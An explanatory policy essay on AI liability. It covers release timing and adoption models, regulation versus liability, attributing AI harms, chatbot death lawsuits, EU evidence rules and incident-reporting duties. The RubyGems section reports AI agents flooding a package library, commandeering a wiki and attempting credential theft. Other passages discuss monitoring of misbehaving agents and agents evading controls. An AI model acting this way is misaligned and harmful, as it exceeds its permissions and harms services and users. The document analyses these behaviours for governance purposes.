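Two papers from 1974 showed that when a decision can't be undone, waiting has value even for someone indifferent to risk, because it keeps a choice open until better information arrives. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, considered the development of natural land. A society that preserves a valley this year can still build there next year, but it can't get the valley back once it has built. Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* showed that a planner who replaces uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

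Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a model brings $10 billion in its first year. Later years bring another $100 billion if the model is safe, but there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous and does $600 billion of harm instead. On average, immediate release is worth 10 + 90 − 60, or $40 billion, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would approve it.

Now suppose that a year of tests will show whether the model is safe. A society that waits loses the first $10 billion, but then releases only a safe model, which is worth $90 billion on average. Waiting is better than immediate release by $50 billion. If instead society could withdraw a dangerous model before it did any harm, immediate release would be worth $100 billion and there would be no reason to wait. The value of waiting therefore depends both on irreversibility and on learning something in the meantime.

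A solvent developer that had to pay for all the harm and received all the benefits would make the same calculation and wait, so liability does not in principle conflict with caution. But a developer with only $50 billion counts the possible $600 billion loss as $50 billion, because it cannot lose more than it has. It values immediate release at $95 billion and waiting at $90 billion, so it releases immediately.

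### Two models of how fast to adopt AI

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study this question using a model of a whole economy. The economy has many sectors, each of which uses an old technology and can switch to a new one. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If the disaster comes, some sectors can return to the old technology and others cannot. The harm grows in proportion to the new technology's quality, on the reasoning that a more capable tool does more damage when people misuse it.

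Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will come, but each year without one makes it less likely. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn whether a disaster will come at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology. They defend this by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

A sector should adopt a new technology when the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. That expected loss is large at first and shrinks as a disaster comes to seem less likely, so the best policy is to start with the least dangerous sectors and add others over time. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

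Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance that a disaster will ever come and an average wait of 20 years if it does. Half the sectors using the new technology would then be stuck with it, and annual damages would range from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years. Putting the values into their formula shows that even the safest sector should wait roughly 18 years before switching. One reason is that learning is slow. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one will ever come has fallen only from 20% to about 8%.

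They also found that faster progress can justify slower adoption. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster progress makes the damage from a disaster grow faster, and because the technology's distant benefits are so large, a short delay sacrifices little by comparison. This holds only in sectors where the damage would exceed the technology's own output. Where the damage would be smaller, faster progress favours faster adoption.

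Private companies switch too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. In one illustration, a sector would do damage worth four times its output but bear only half of that damage. A tax on using the technology can correct this if each sector's tax equals the expected damage that its companies ignore. If a government can't set such taxes, it can at least ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Acemoglu and Lensman compare this approach to the AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

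The taxes are a form of regulation set in advance, but liability also has a role under the same mathematics. If companies had to pay for all the damage, and could afford to, the gap would disappear and no tax would be needed. Acemoglu and Lensman set aside taxes imposed after a disaster, partly because companies might not believe they would be imposed. By then, every company able to abandon the technology would have done so, and the tax would not change any company's choice of technology. Court awards may be more credible, since victims have their own reasons to collect.

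Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about speed. His paper *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025) assumes instead that regulators learn about harm only when people use AI in the real world, so a delay teaches them nothing. Faster adoption then reveals problems sooner, which lets regulators react sooner, and it brings the productivity gains earlier. The argument is stronger when society can reverse adoption. According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary by Economic Policy, the journal that published the paper, Gans has in mind harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory, such as misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers.

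The conclusion of the release example depends on this assumption. If a year of testing reveals nothing, a society that waits faces the same decision a year later with no more information. It has also lost the first $10 billion, so release is worth $30 billion on average instead of $40 billion. Waiting is then a mistake, even though the harm is just as large and irreversible.

A limited release is a middle course. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans advises avoiding a pause and running more small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. Suppose a release to 5% of users would show within a year whether the model is dangerous. The trial brings in $0.5 billion and carries a 10% chance of $30 billion in harm. Including an average of $90 billion from the later release of a safe model, its average value is 0.5 + 90 − 3, or $87.5 billion, nearly as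 much as waiting for a perfect test.

But this works only if 5% of the users can do no more than 5% of the harm. If one user with a dangerous model could cause the full $600 billion loss, the trial is worth $30.5 billion. A small trial is a sensible way to find out whether a tutoring system makes pupils lazy, but a poor way to find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. A developer can test for that ability before release.

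Acemoglu and Lensman's model describes a different way of learning from Gans's, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. Acemoglu and Lensman say that early adoption might help people learn, which could justify experiments in a few sectors, but that it might also increase the risk. The practical question is which harms people can discover without releasing the technology widely, and neither paper provides data to answer it.

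The disagreement matters for outcome-based triggers, which also rely on learning from use. Lawmakers who wait for harm before they act are in the position Gans describes. His reasoning supports waiting when the earliest harms are small and society can still change course, but much less so when the first serious harm is irreversible. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) looks at research instead of adoption and finds that, in many scenarios, liability and other tools applied after the fact work better than restrictions set in advance. A developer that can't pay damages is an obvious candidate for an exception.

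### When both work better than either

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles focus more on which combination of rules to use when an algorithm's harm to outsiders is uncertain than on how fast to release AI. They found that neither compulsory testing nor regulatory approval is enough by itself. When testing costs little, however, combining compulsory tests with liability comes close to the best possible outcome, even if developers can't pay for all the harm. Tests supply the information that Acemoglu and Lensman want society to wait for, and liability gives developers a reason to act on it. But tests before release can't supply that information if the harm appears only in use, as Gans fears.

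Shavell had reached a similar result for accidents in general. A regulator that can't tell safe firms from dangerous ones has to set a single standard, which will be too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability makes each firm respond to its own level of risk, but the response is weaker if the firm couldn't pay the full damages or might not be sued. If lawmakers use both, the standard guarantees a minimum level of care and the threat of damages pushes the more dangerous firms above it. The standard can then be lower than it would need to be without liability, which saves the safest firms money.

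In Shavell's example, firms could cause anywhere between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Under regulation alone, the best standard would make every firm spend $86.12 on care, which is the right amount only for a firm that would cause $55,000 of harm.

| Each firm's assets | Chance of a lawsuit after harm | Better of the two if used alone | Best standard when used with liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
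| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

If firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, the standard affects only those that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. The others spend more than the standard requires because they fear being sued. With $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of being sued, liability is too weak to push any firm above the standard, so adding it to regulation brings no benefit. If firms could pay in full and were certain to be sued, liability alone would be best. Between these extremes, using both is best.

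A frontier developer can be at both extremes, depending on the size of the harm. It can pay for the harm its model does to a single hospital, so liability alone is enough if the patient is also sure to sue. A developer with $50 billion that might cause $1 trillion of harm has far less at stake, relative to the damage, than any firm in the table. For that risk, Shavell's model suggests that liability would add nothing to a good safety standard.

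The model assumes that the regulator can set a good standard because it knows how much each dollar of care reduces the risk. No AI regulator knows that, so a standard could easily be too low or require the wrong precautions. Even a weak threat of damages might then reduce the risk further.

Firms can also misjudge the risk, and Shavell extended the model to include a part of the harm that only the regulator can see. Firms assume this part is $10,000. If it is really $20,000, the best standard to use alongside liability rises from $70 to $81 (for firms with $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued). If it is really zero, firms already take more than enough care because they overestimate the harm, and it is best to set no standard. By the same logic, a regulator should demand more of AI developers when it has evidence that they underestimate a danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect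 the developers most eager to release to make this mistake.

Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson found another reason to combine liability with regulation in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990). In their model, firms subject to negligence law don't know how much care a court will demand, so some take too little care in the hope that the court will be lenient. A minimum standard rules out the lowest levels of care, and it can be set below the ideal level because liability still encourages firms to do more. AI developers have little case law on what reasonable care means, so the argument fits them well for now, but it will weaken as courts decide more cases.

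These results don't settle whether a firm that meets the standard should still be liable. In Shavell's model it should be, because otherwise no firm would have a reason to exceed the minimum. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, worry more about mistakes by courts. Unpredictable lawsuits can discourage innovation that would benefit society more than it benefits the innovator. They would therefore let compliance with a safety standard rule out liability completely in some situations and only reduce the penalty in others.

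Ball's liability shield for certified AI developers follows the same reasoning. The downside of such a shield depends on how good the standard is. A fully protected developer has no financial reason to look for dangers the certifying body has overlooked, but a developer facing reduced damages still has some.

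## Can a harm be traced to a particular model and a responsible party?

In Shavell's model, the threat of damages weakens as the chance of a lawsuit falls. People hurt by an AI system can sue only if they can work out whom to sue and what for. Attribution means answering four questions:

- Was an AI system involved?
- Which system was it?
- Who answers for it: the developer of the model, a company that modified it, the business that deployed it or the person who used it?
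- Would the harm have happened without it?

In the hospital example, the first two questions are easy, because a clerk was giving the agent instructions when it deleted the bookings. The hospital's contract identifies the software firm, and the firm knows whose model it bought. The patient would have the most trouble with the last question, since she has to prove that an earlier scan would have prevented her collapse. The victim of a stolen bank login may never be able to answer even the first. Weil expects AI harm to be traceable, while van der Merwe and colleagues doubt it, and each side is right about some kinds of harm.

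### The attack on RubyGems

RubyGems, run by the non-profit Ruby Central, is a public library where programmers share packages of ready-made code for the programming language Ruby. On 11 May 2026, new accounts began appearing every two or three minutes and uploading files in bulk, according to Mesazhi's *OpenAI konfirmon se agjentët e inteligjencës artificiale shkaktuan ndërprerje të një shërbimi*, which carries a report from the Turkish agency Anadolu. A member of the RubyGems security team called it a "major malicious attack", and the site closed new registrations for four days.

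Early reports counted more than 500 malicious or junk packages, and later ones more than 2,000. Nobody quoted in the May coverage blamed an AI company. OODA Loop's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* referred to "threat actors" and bots. Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* quoted Ruby Central's Marty Haught describing a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign". Researchers at the security company Socket suspected AI because of the speed of the uploads and the names on them, but did not single out any company.

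On 11 September, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx published a report saying they believed internal OpenAI agents had written the packages. Infosecurity Magazine, which attributes the report to the non-profit Nightingale Collective, describes the evidence. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their name or listed it as their author. The code looked machine-written. The agents had behaved much like another group of agents, which had taken over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board. Both groups had opened 49 of the same files and used the same methods to retrieve them. In addition, 1,397 of the packages mentioned an outside web service that the wiki agents had relied on heavily.

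Some of these clues are stronger than others. Anyone can type "oai" into a name field, including someone who wants to frame OpenAI. Machine-written code shows at most that the author used some language model, as many human programmers do. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, the software developer Willison (2026) found the resemblance to the wiki agents most convincing, because OpenAI had already confirmed that those agents were its own, which gave the researchers a known case to compare against.

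OpenAI then confirmed the incident and said its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet so they could "carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". Much of what they collected was public, mostly documents from British local councils. But the researchers also found that the agents had tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not mention this or name a model in the statement quoted by The Standard.

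RubyGems published its own findings the same day. It found no evidence that the attempted theft succeeded and could not determine whether AI agents had created or published the packages. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* wrongly attributes the researchers' conclusion to RubyGems.

After four months, and with its own server records, RubyGems still could not answer the first of the four questions. OpenAI was best placed to answer it but had apparently not told RubyGems. Willison thought that either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs, even after it knew about two similar ones, or it had found the attack and chosen to keep quiet.

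If Ruby Central had wanted compensation in June for its staff's lost time, it might have been able to sue an unnamed defendant and then demand records from the internet companies that carried the traffic, as American courts often allow. That takes money and lawyers, and the records may lead only to a rented server. Once OpenAI had confirmed its role, it became much easier to establish who was responsible and what had caused the harm. OpenAI had built the agents and was running them itself, so it had no customer to share the blame with, and RubyGems would not have closed registrations without the flood.

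### Would it have happened anyway?

In chatbot cases, the user's account usually shows which product was involved, and the chat log records what it wrote. The parties tend to argue instead about what the user would have done without the chatbot.

Lawyers call the usual more-likely-than-not test of causation the but-for test. In a negligence case, the court imagines the same events with only the defendant's carelessness removed. The hospital's patient would therefore compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had asked for confirmation before deleting anything, rather than if the hospital had no agent. This comparison helps her case if that simple precaution would have saved the appointment, but hurts it if the clerk would have clicked "yes" without reading.

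The test is awkward when a model gives only part of the help. Let p₀ be the chance of harm without the model and p₁ the chance with it. If the harm occurs, and the model never prevents a harm that would otherwise have happened, the chance that the model made the difference is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

The chance that the model's help made the difference is more than half only if the help more than doubled the risk of harm. Suppose a hacker has a 30% chance of breaking into a company alone and a 50% chance with a model's help. If he gets in, the chance that the help mattered is 20/50, or 40%. On those numbers alone the company loses its case, although the model raised the risk by two-thirds. The company could still win with better evidence about the individual case, such as a log showing that the hacker was stuck for a week until the model solved his problem.

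A slight increase in risk across many users is even harder to trace. Imagine a chatbot with ten million users, 1,000 of whom would make a serious mistake with their medication each year without it. Bad advice from the chatbot raises the number to 1,050. The chatbot has injured 50 people, but nobody knows which 50, and each of the 1,050 can show only a 4.8% chance of being one of the extra cases. If they all sued, they would all lose, and the developer would pay nothing. If the chatbot instead tripled the number to 3,000, each person would have a two-thirds chance of being one of the extra cases. All of them might win, including the 1,000 who would have made the mistake anyway.

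A court could correct both errors by awarding each victim a share of the loss equal to the probability that the defendant caused it. In the first case, 1,050 people would each receive 4.8% of their losses, which adds up to the cost of 50 injuries. American courts seldom do this. The best-known departure from the ordinary rules is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), which involved DES, a drug that had injured the daughters of women who took it in pregnancy. The daughters could not discover which company had made their mothers' pills, so the California Supreme Court let them recover from the manufacturers in proportion to market share. But those companies had made the same drug from the same formula, while AI models differ a great deal. *Sindell* also addressed uncertainty about which company was responsible, so it would not help a plaintiff who can't show that the product caused the injury.

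A human decision also often comes between the model and the harm. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an intervening cause, much like a third person's misuse of a product, though a defendant with a special duty to the victim can still be liable. Sometimes the human's role is disputed. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that one man is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but that prosecutors dropped the charges against her for insufficient evidence.

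### The chatbot death cases

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets users talk to artificial characters. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which later employed both of them. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with the app's chatbots. The complaint, as described in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026), alleged that the app lacked proper protections, that Sewell formed a relationship with a chatbot and withdrew from his family, and that the platform did not respond adequately when he mentioned self-harm. It also said he was exchanging messages with the chatbot in the moments before he died. Each of these allegations suggests a precaution that might have prevented his death, and a jury would have had to decide whether any of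 those precautions would probably have worked.

The case never reached a jury. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused the defendants' request to dismiss it on free-speech grounds and let the product liability claims go ahead. She accepted that the app could be a product, as long as the claims concerned its design and not the ideas its characters expressed. The legal guide Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) counts default settings, reinforcement loops and missing safeguards as design under this approach. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes the ruling as a sign that courts are becoming more willing to treat software as a product. But a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it had caused the death.

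The defendants settled the case in January 2026, along with four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, and did not disclose the terms. The settlement left open whether the design was defective, whether it caused the death, and how Character.AI, its founders and Google would have shared any damages. Conway's reasoning may persuade other judges but does not bind them.

*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, could produce a fuller answer. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, say that ChatGPT encouraged him. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), their strict liability claim is that the chatbot failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. This test focuses on the product's behaviour rather than on how careful OpenAI was.

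OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company's court filing attributes it to misuse and breaches of the terms of service. OpenAI also cites Adam's messages, in which he reportedly said that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11, that people he turned to had ignored him, and that a change in medication had made him worse.

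An earlier illness does not excuse a defendant who made it worse, because tort law generally requires defendants to take victims as they find them. But the illness can still support the claim that Adam would have died anyway. The misuse argument depends more on foreseeability, and a company that runs a chatbot can easily foresee that a teenager will talk to it about his distress. The Raines' lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The terms of service may also count for less with a 16-year-old, since minors can usually cancel their contracts.

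In February 2026 a California judge coordinated *Raine* with 11 other suits. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without testing how its "sycophantic design" (its tendency to agree with users) would affect users' mental health, according to the National Law Review. In four of the eight cases covered by the original request for coordination, the plaintiffs also rely on a California law against deliberately helping someone commit suicide (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). If a court found that OpenAI had broken that law, those plaintiffs could more easily prove negligence. Coordination lets the plaintiffs share evidence about the design, but each still has to prove what caused their own loss.

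Two deaths on the same day can raise separate causal questions. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The two estates sued OpenAI in different courts, and both blamed ChatGPT for feeding his delusions. OpenAI asked a federal judge to throw out the suit from Soelberg's estate because it overlapped with the other. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether the design caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's. The complaint claims that neither death would have occurred "but for" Soelberg's relationship with ChatGPT, though it also mentions his divorce and his struggles with alcohol.

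The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, have tried to exclude other causes from the start. They say that he had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family conflict, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). They also say the police identified long philosophical conversations with an AI as a contributing factor. That would be useful evidence, but a factor can contribute to a death that would have happened without it. Their second argument may be easier to prove. Their son asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died, and nobody told them. A jury would then have to decide whether a warning would have saved him, but not why he was in danger.

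Plaintiffs in 41 suits over the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in February 2026, make a similar argument about warnings. OpenAI had closed the attacker's first account the previous June without telling the police. The plaintiffs say that two employees had recommended contacting the authorities, while OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for doing so. The plaintiffs would have to persuade a court that the police would have acted on a tip in June and thereby prevented an attack eight months later. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) describes a filing in which OpenAI said that use of the account had fallen from about 30 messages a day to about three by November 2025, and that none of its more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

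OpenAI also argued in that filing that ChatGPT is a "dynamic online service", not a product, so the question Conway answered in Florida is now in dispute in California. The company rejects any comparison with psychotherapists, who in California may have to protect people their patients threaten. On 17 December the judge was due to hear OpenAI's request to move the case to British Columbia and a request from the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal* to unseal the records.

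By early December 2026 these rulings had decided which claims could proceed but not whether a chatbot had caused a death. On 25 November OpenAI was asking a Florida court to dismiss suits over a shooting at Florida State University (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). On 1 December KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* still treated OpenAI's legal responsibility in the coordinated cases as an open question.

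State governments can avoid some of this difficulty because consumer protection laws often let them seek penalties for misleading the public without proving that the product injured a particular person. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026, accusing it of promoting ChatGPT as safe even though its design endangered children and other vulnerable people (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). This approach could work even for the chatbot that caused 50 untraceable injuries. But it depends on a misleading claim, so a company that had honestly described the same risk might escape penalties.

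### Laws that make proof easier

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The software firm in the hospital example could not argue that its agent had locked out the staff on its own, and OpenAI could not use that defence if Ruby Central sued it in California.

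The statute leaves most other defences in place. Defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was partly at fault. The software firm could blame the clerk's vague instruction, or argue that nobody could have foreseen the lockout. AB 316 doesn't help a victim identify the system involved, and it doesn't set out how a developer and a deployer should divide the damages. It also doesn't close the gap in hacking law that Weil described, because it deals with civil claims and not with criminal intent.

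The European Union has gone further by changing the rules of evidence. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states had until that date to write it into national law. A victim still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence in its possession, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must also presume some of what she would otherwise have to prove:

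| What the court has before it | What it presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
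| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example for technical reasons, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

The last presumption suits AI best, because a victim can rarely explain why a large model produced a particular answer. Its value will vary by country. German judges must normally be fully convinced of a fact, so allowing them to accept a "likely" link makes a claim considerably easier to prove. In Ireland, where the ordinary civil standard is already the balance of probabilities, the presumption may change little.

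The company can rebut each of these presumptions. If a case like *Raine* were brought in Europe, the family could probably obtain the chat logs and internal test results, and the court might presume a causal link. OpenAI could answer with the same evidence about earlier suicidal thoughts.

The directive also makes it easier to find someone to sue. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can seek compensation from the product's importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If she can't identify any such company, a distributor that fails to name one within a month of her request can be liable. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control also counts as a manufacturer. When several companies are liable for the same damage, she can claim the full amount from any of them.

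But only individuals can claim, and the directive generally does not cover damage to business property and data, or purely financial loss. Neither a European equivalent of RubyGems nor a hospital that had lost income could claim under it. The presumptions all concern a product that the victim has already identified, so they would not help a victim discover that the thief had used AI to steal a bank login.

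In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. If a victim proved that a company had broken a duty of care, courts could have presumed that the breach influenced the AI's output, or its failure to produce one. The victim would still have had to show that the output led to the loss. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement. Fault claims therefore still depend on each country's ordinary rules of proof. Such claims include many against businesses that use AI badly but did not make it, and those for losses the Product Liability Directive does not cover.

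Contracts can shift the cost again after a court has ruled. Terms that make business customers "solely responsible" for an AI's mistakes do not bind the hospital's patient, who never signed them, so she can still sue the developer. The European directive also forbids companies to exclude or limit their liability to the victim by contract, though they can divide the cost between themselves. If the software firm has promised to reimburse the developer, the developer recovers what it pays the patient, and the incentive to take care moves to a firm that can't retrain the model. If the software firm goes bankrupt, its promise is worth little and the developer bears the loss.

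### Logs, identifiers and watermarks

Better records would help answer the earlier questions more than the last one. A useful log records the exact version of the model, the instructions it received, the tools it used and what it did with them. The version matters because companies often change a model without changing the product's name. With such a log, the hospital could see whether its agent had misread the clerk's instruction or the software firm had configured the agent badly.

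However, the company that holds the log is often the one victims want to sue, and a log only helps if someone knows there is something to look for. OpenAI presumably had records of its agents in May, but RubyGems couldn't search them. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI has asked the court to keep the full chat history of more than 29,000 messages sealed, citing the Canadian police investigation. Even a complete log doesn't show what the user would have done without the chatbot. Detailed logs of private conversations also create a privacy risk, which grows the longer a company keeps them.

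Agent identifiers would help outsiders without access to the logs. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed giving each running AI system an identifier that the people and services dealing with it could check. The "oai" labels on RubyGems accidentally served as crude identifiers, but anyone could have forged them. A reliable identifier would need a cryptographic signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, and a register showing which company is responsible for the key.

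An agent evading its developer's controls might leave out its signature. Services such as RubyGems could respond by refusing uploads from accounts with neither a valid agent identifier nor proof of a human owner. This would have made the May flood harder to carry out anonymously. It would also burden the volunteers who write much of the library's code, some of whom have good reasons to stay anonymous.

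Provenance marks are attached to a model's output. One kind is a signed label stored in a file to record its origin. Another is a watermark, such as a slight statistical bias in word choice that a detector can recognise in a long enough passage. Such a watermark could connect a fraudulent letter to a particular company's model. But users can strip a label by copying the content into a new file, and rewriting the text weakens a watermark. A mark identifies the model but not its user, so investigators would still need the company's account records.

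All of these aids depend on somebody controlling the model while it runs. A developer gives up that control when it releases the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, for anyone to download. A user can then run the model on a private computer, where the developer keeps no log and issues no identifier. Watermarking usually happens in the software that picks each word, and the user can delete the watermarking code. Some researchers have tried to build watermarks into the weights, but further training can weaken or remove them.

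Further training also makes it harder to say which model caused a harm. A criminal might use a model after one stranger removed its safeguards and another combined it with a second model. The original developer could argue that these changes caused the harm, and the victim would answer that the developer should have expected them. Whoever modified the model may be anonymous or unable to pay damages. European law makes it even harder to hold someone liable because it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in the software.

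Open release helps investigators in one way. If the police seize a computer with the model on it, independent experts can test whether that exact copy gives the help the victim alleges, without asking the developer for access. Businesses that host open models for paying customers can also keep logs. The hardest case is a model running on a private machine that nobody finds, because the victim has no record to request and no company that could confirm its part, as OpenAI eventually did for RubyGems.

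## What must be monitored and reported after release?

RubyGems learned who had flooded its site only after outside researchers published their evidence and OpenAI confirmed it. How soon a victim or regulator learns of such an event depends on what developers monitor and which events the law requires them to report.

### From log to incident report

Monitoring starts with logs. When customers use a model over the internet, every request passes through the computers of the developer or a company hosting the model. Whoever runs those computers can keep detailed records, linked to users' accounts, that help to trace a harm. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically. Providers and the businesses that use these systems will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

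Nobody can read all of this, so classifiers screen it first. A classifier is a model trained to recognise one kind of content, such as instructions for making a weapon. Employees then review some of the conversations that the classifiers flag as suspicious. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's obligations in California and Europe, lists both classifiers and human review among its tools.

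This kind of screening suits users who ask for something forbidden, but it works less well when a model misbehaves on an ordinary request, because nothing the user typed looks suspicious. OpenAI's alignment blog describes one way around this, which is to have internal models review old ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened and look for anything ChatGPT did that might explain the change. The search excludes users whose settings prevent OpenAI from using their data to improve its models.

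OpenAI also monitors agents that write software inside the company. According to AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents*, an automated reviewer has read the records of tens of millions of their tasks and flags misbehaviour within 30 minutes. It caught every case that employees had reported and others they had missed. This is good evidence that the reviewer does better than staff alone, but it doesn't show how many cases both missed.

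Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can receive alerts too. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the company sends the customer's server a message containing only an alert number, and the customer retrieves the details with a key for that project. In the hospital example, an alert about the booking agent would go to the software firm, and the hospital would learn of it only if the firm passed it on.

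People outside the company can report problems through support tickets and web forms. Security researchers can also earn rewards for reporting weaknesses, although OpenAI's scheme excludes some harmless ones, such as a model that can be tricked into using rude language (Woollacott, *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*). These channels help people who know which company's model they are dealing with, but RubyGems did not know.

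Under OpenAI's governance framework, staff decide whether an event counts as a safety incident and how severe it is, then alert the relevant teams. Investigators look for the cause and the extent of the damage, and contain it if necessary. The company also checks whether any law requires a report and, if so, gathers the information for the authorities.

An official learns of an event only after the company has noticed it, classed it as an incident and judged it reportable. If the company doesn't take any one of these steps, the event goes unreported. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI decided not to tell the police about the attacker's account.

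### The reporting duties compared

The EU has separate duties for high-risk systems, under Article 73 of the AI Act, and for general-purpose models in the top risk class, under Article 55. Article 55 sets no deadline in days. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does, and developers can sign it and use it to show that they comply with the Act. In the United States, California's SB 53 has been in force since the start of 2026 (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later.

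| | Reportable event | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days after the provider becomes aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority in the country where it happened | Set by each member state | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
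| AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Serious incident involving a model in the top risk class; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duty: 2 August 2025. Fines: 2 August 2026 |
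| SB 53 | Any of four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |

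Article 73 was due to apply to listed uses from August 2026, but the amendments of July 2026 delayed it by 16 months. They delayed it by a year for AI built into products such as machinery. Once the article applies, a provider will have to investigate each serious incident and tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority must act within seven days of receiving a report. The other three regimes in the table set no comparable deadline for the recipient.

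The California Legislature required every frontier developer to report incidents, but the statute's fine applies only to large developers, so a smaller one can conceal an incident without risking the fine. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public.

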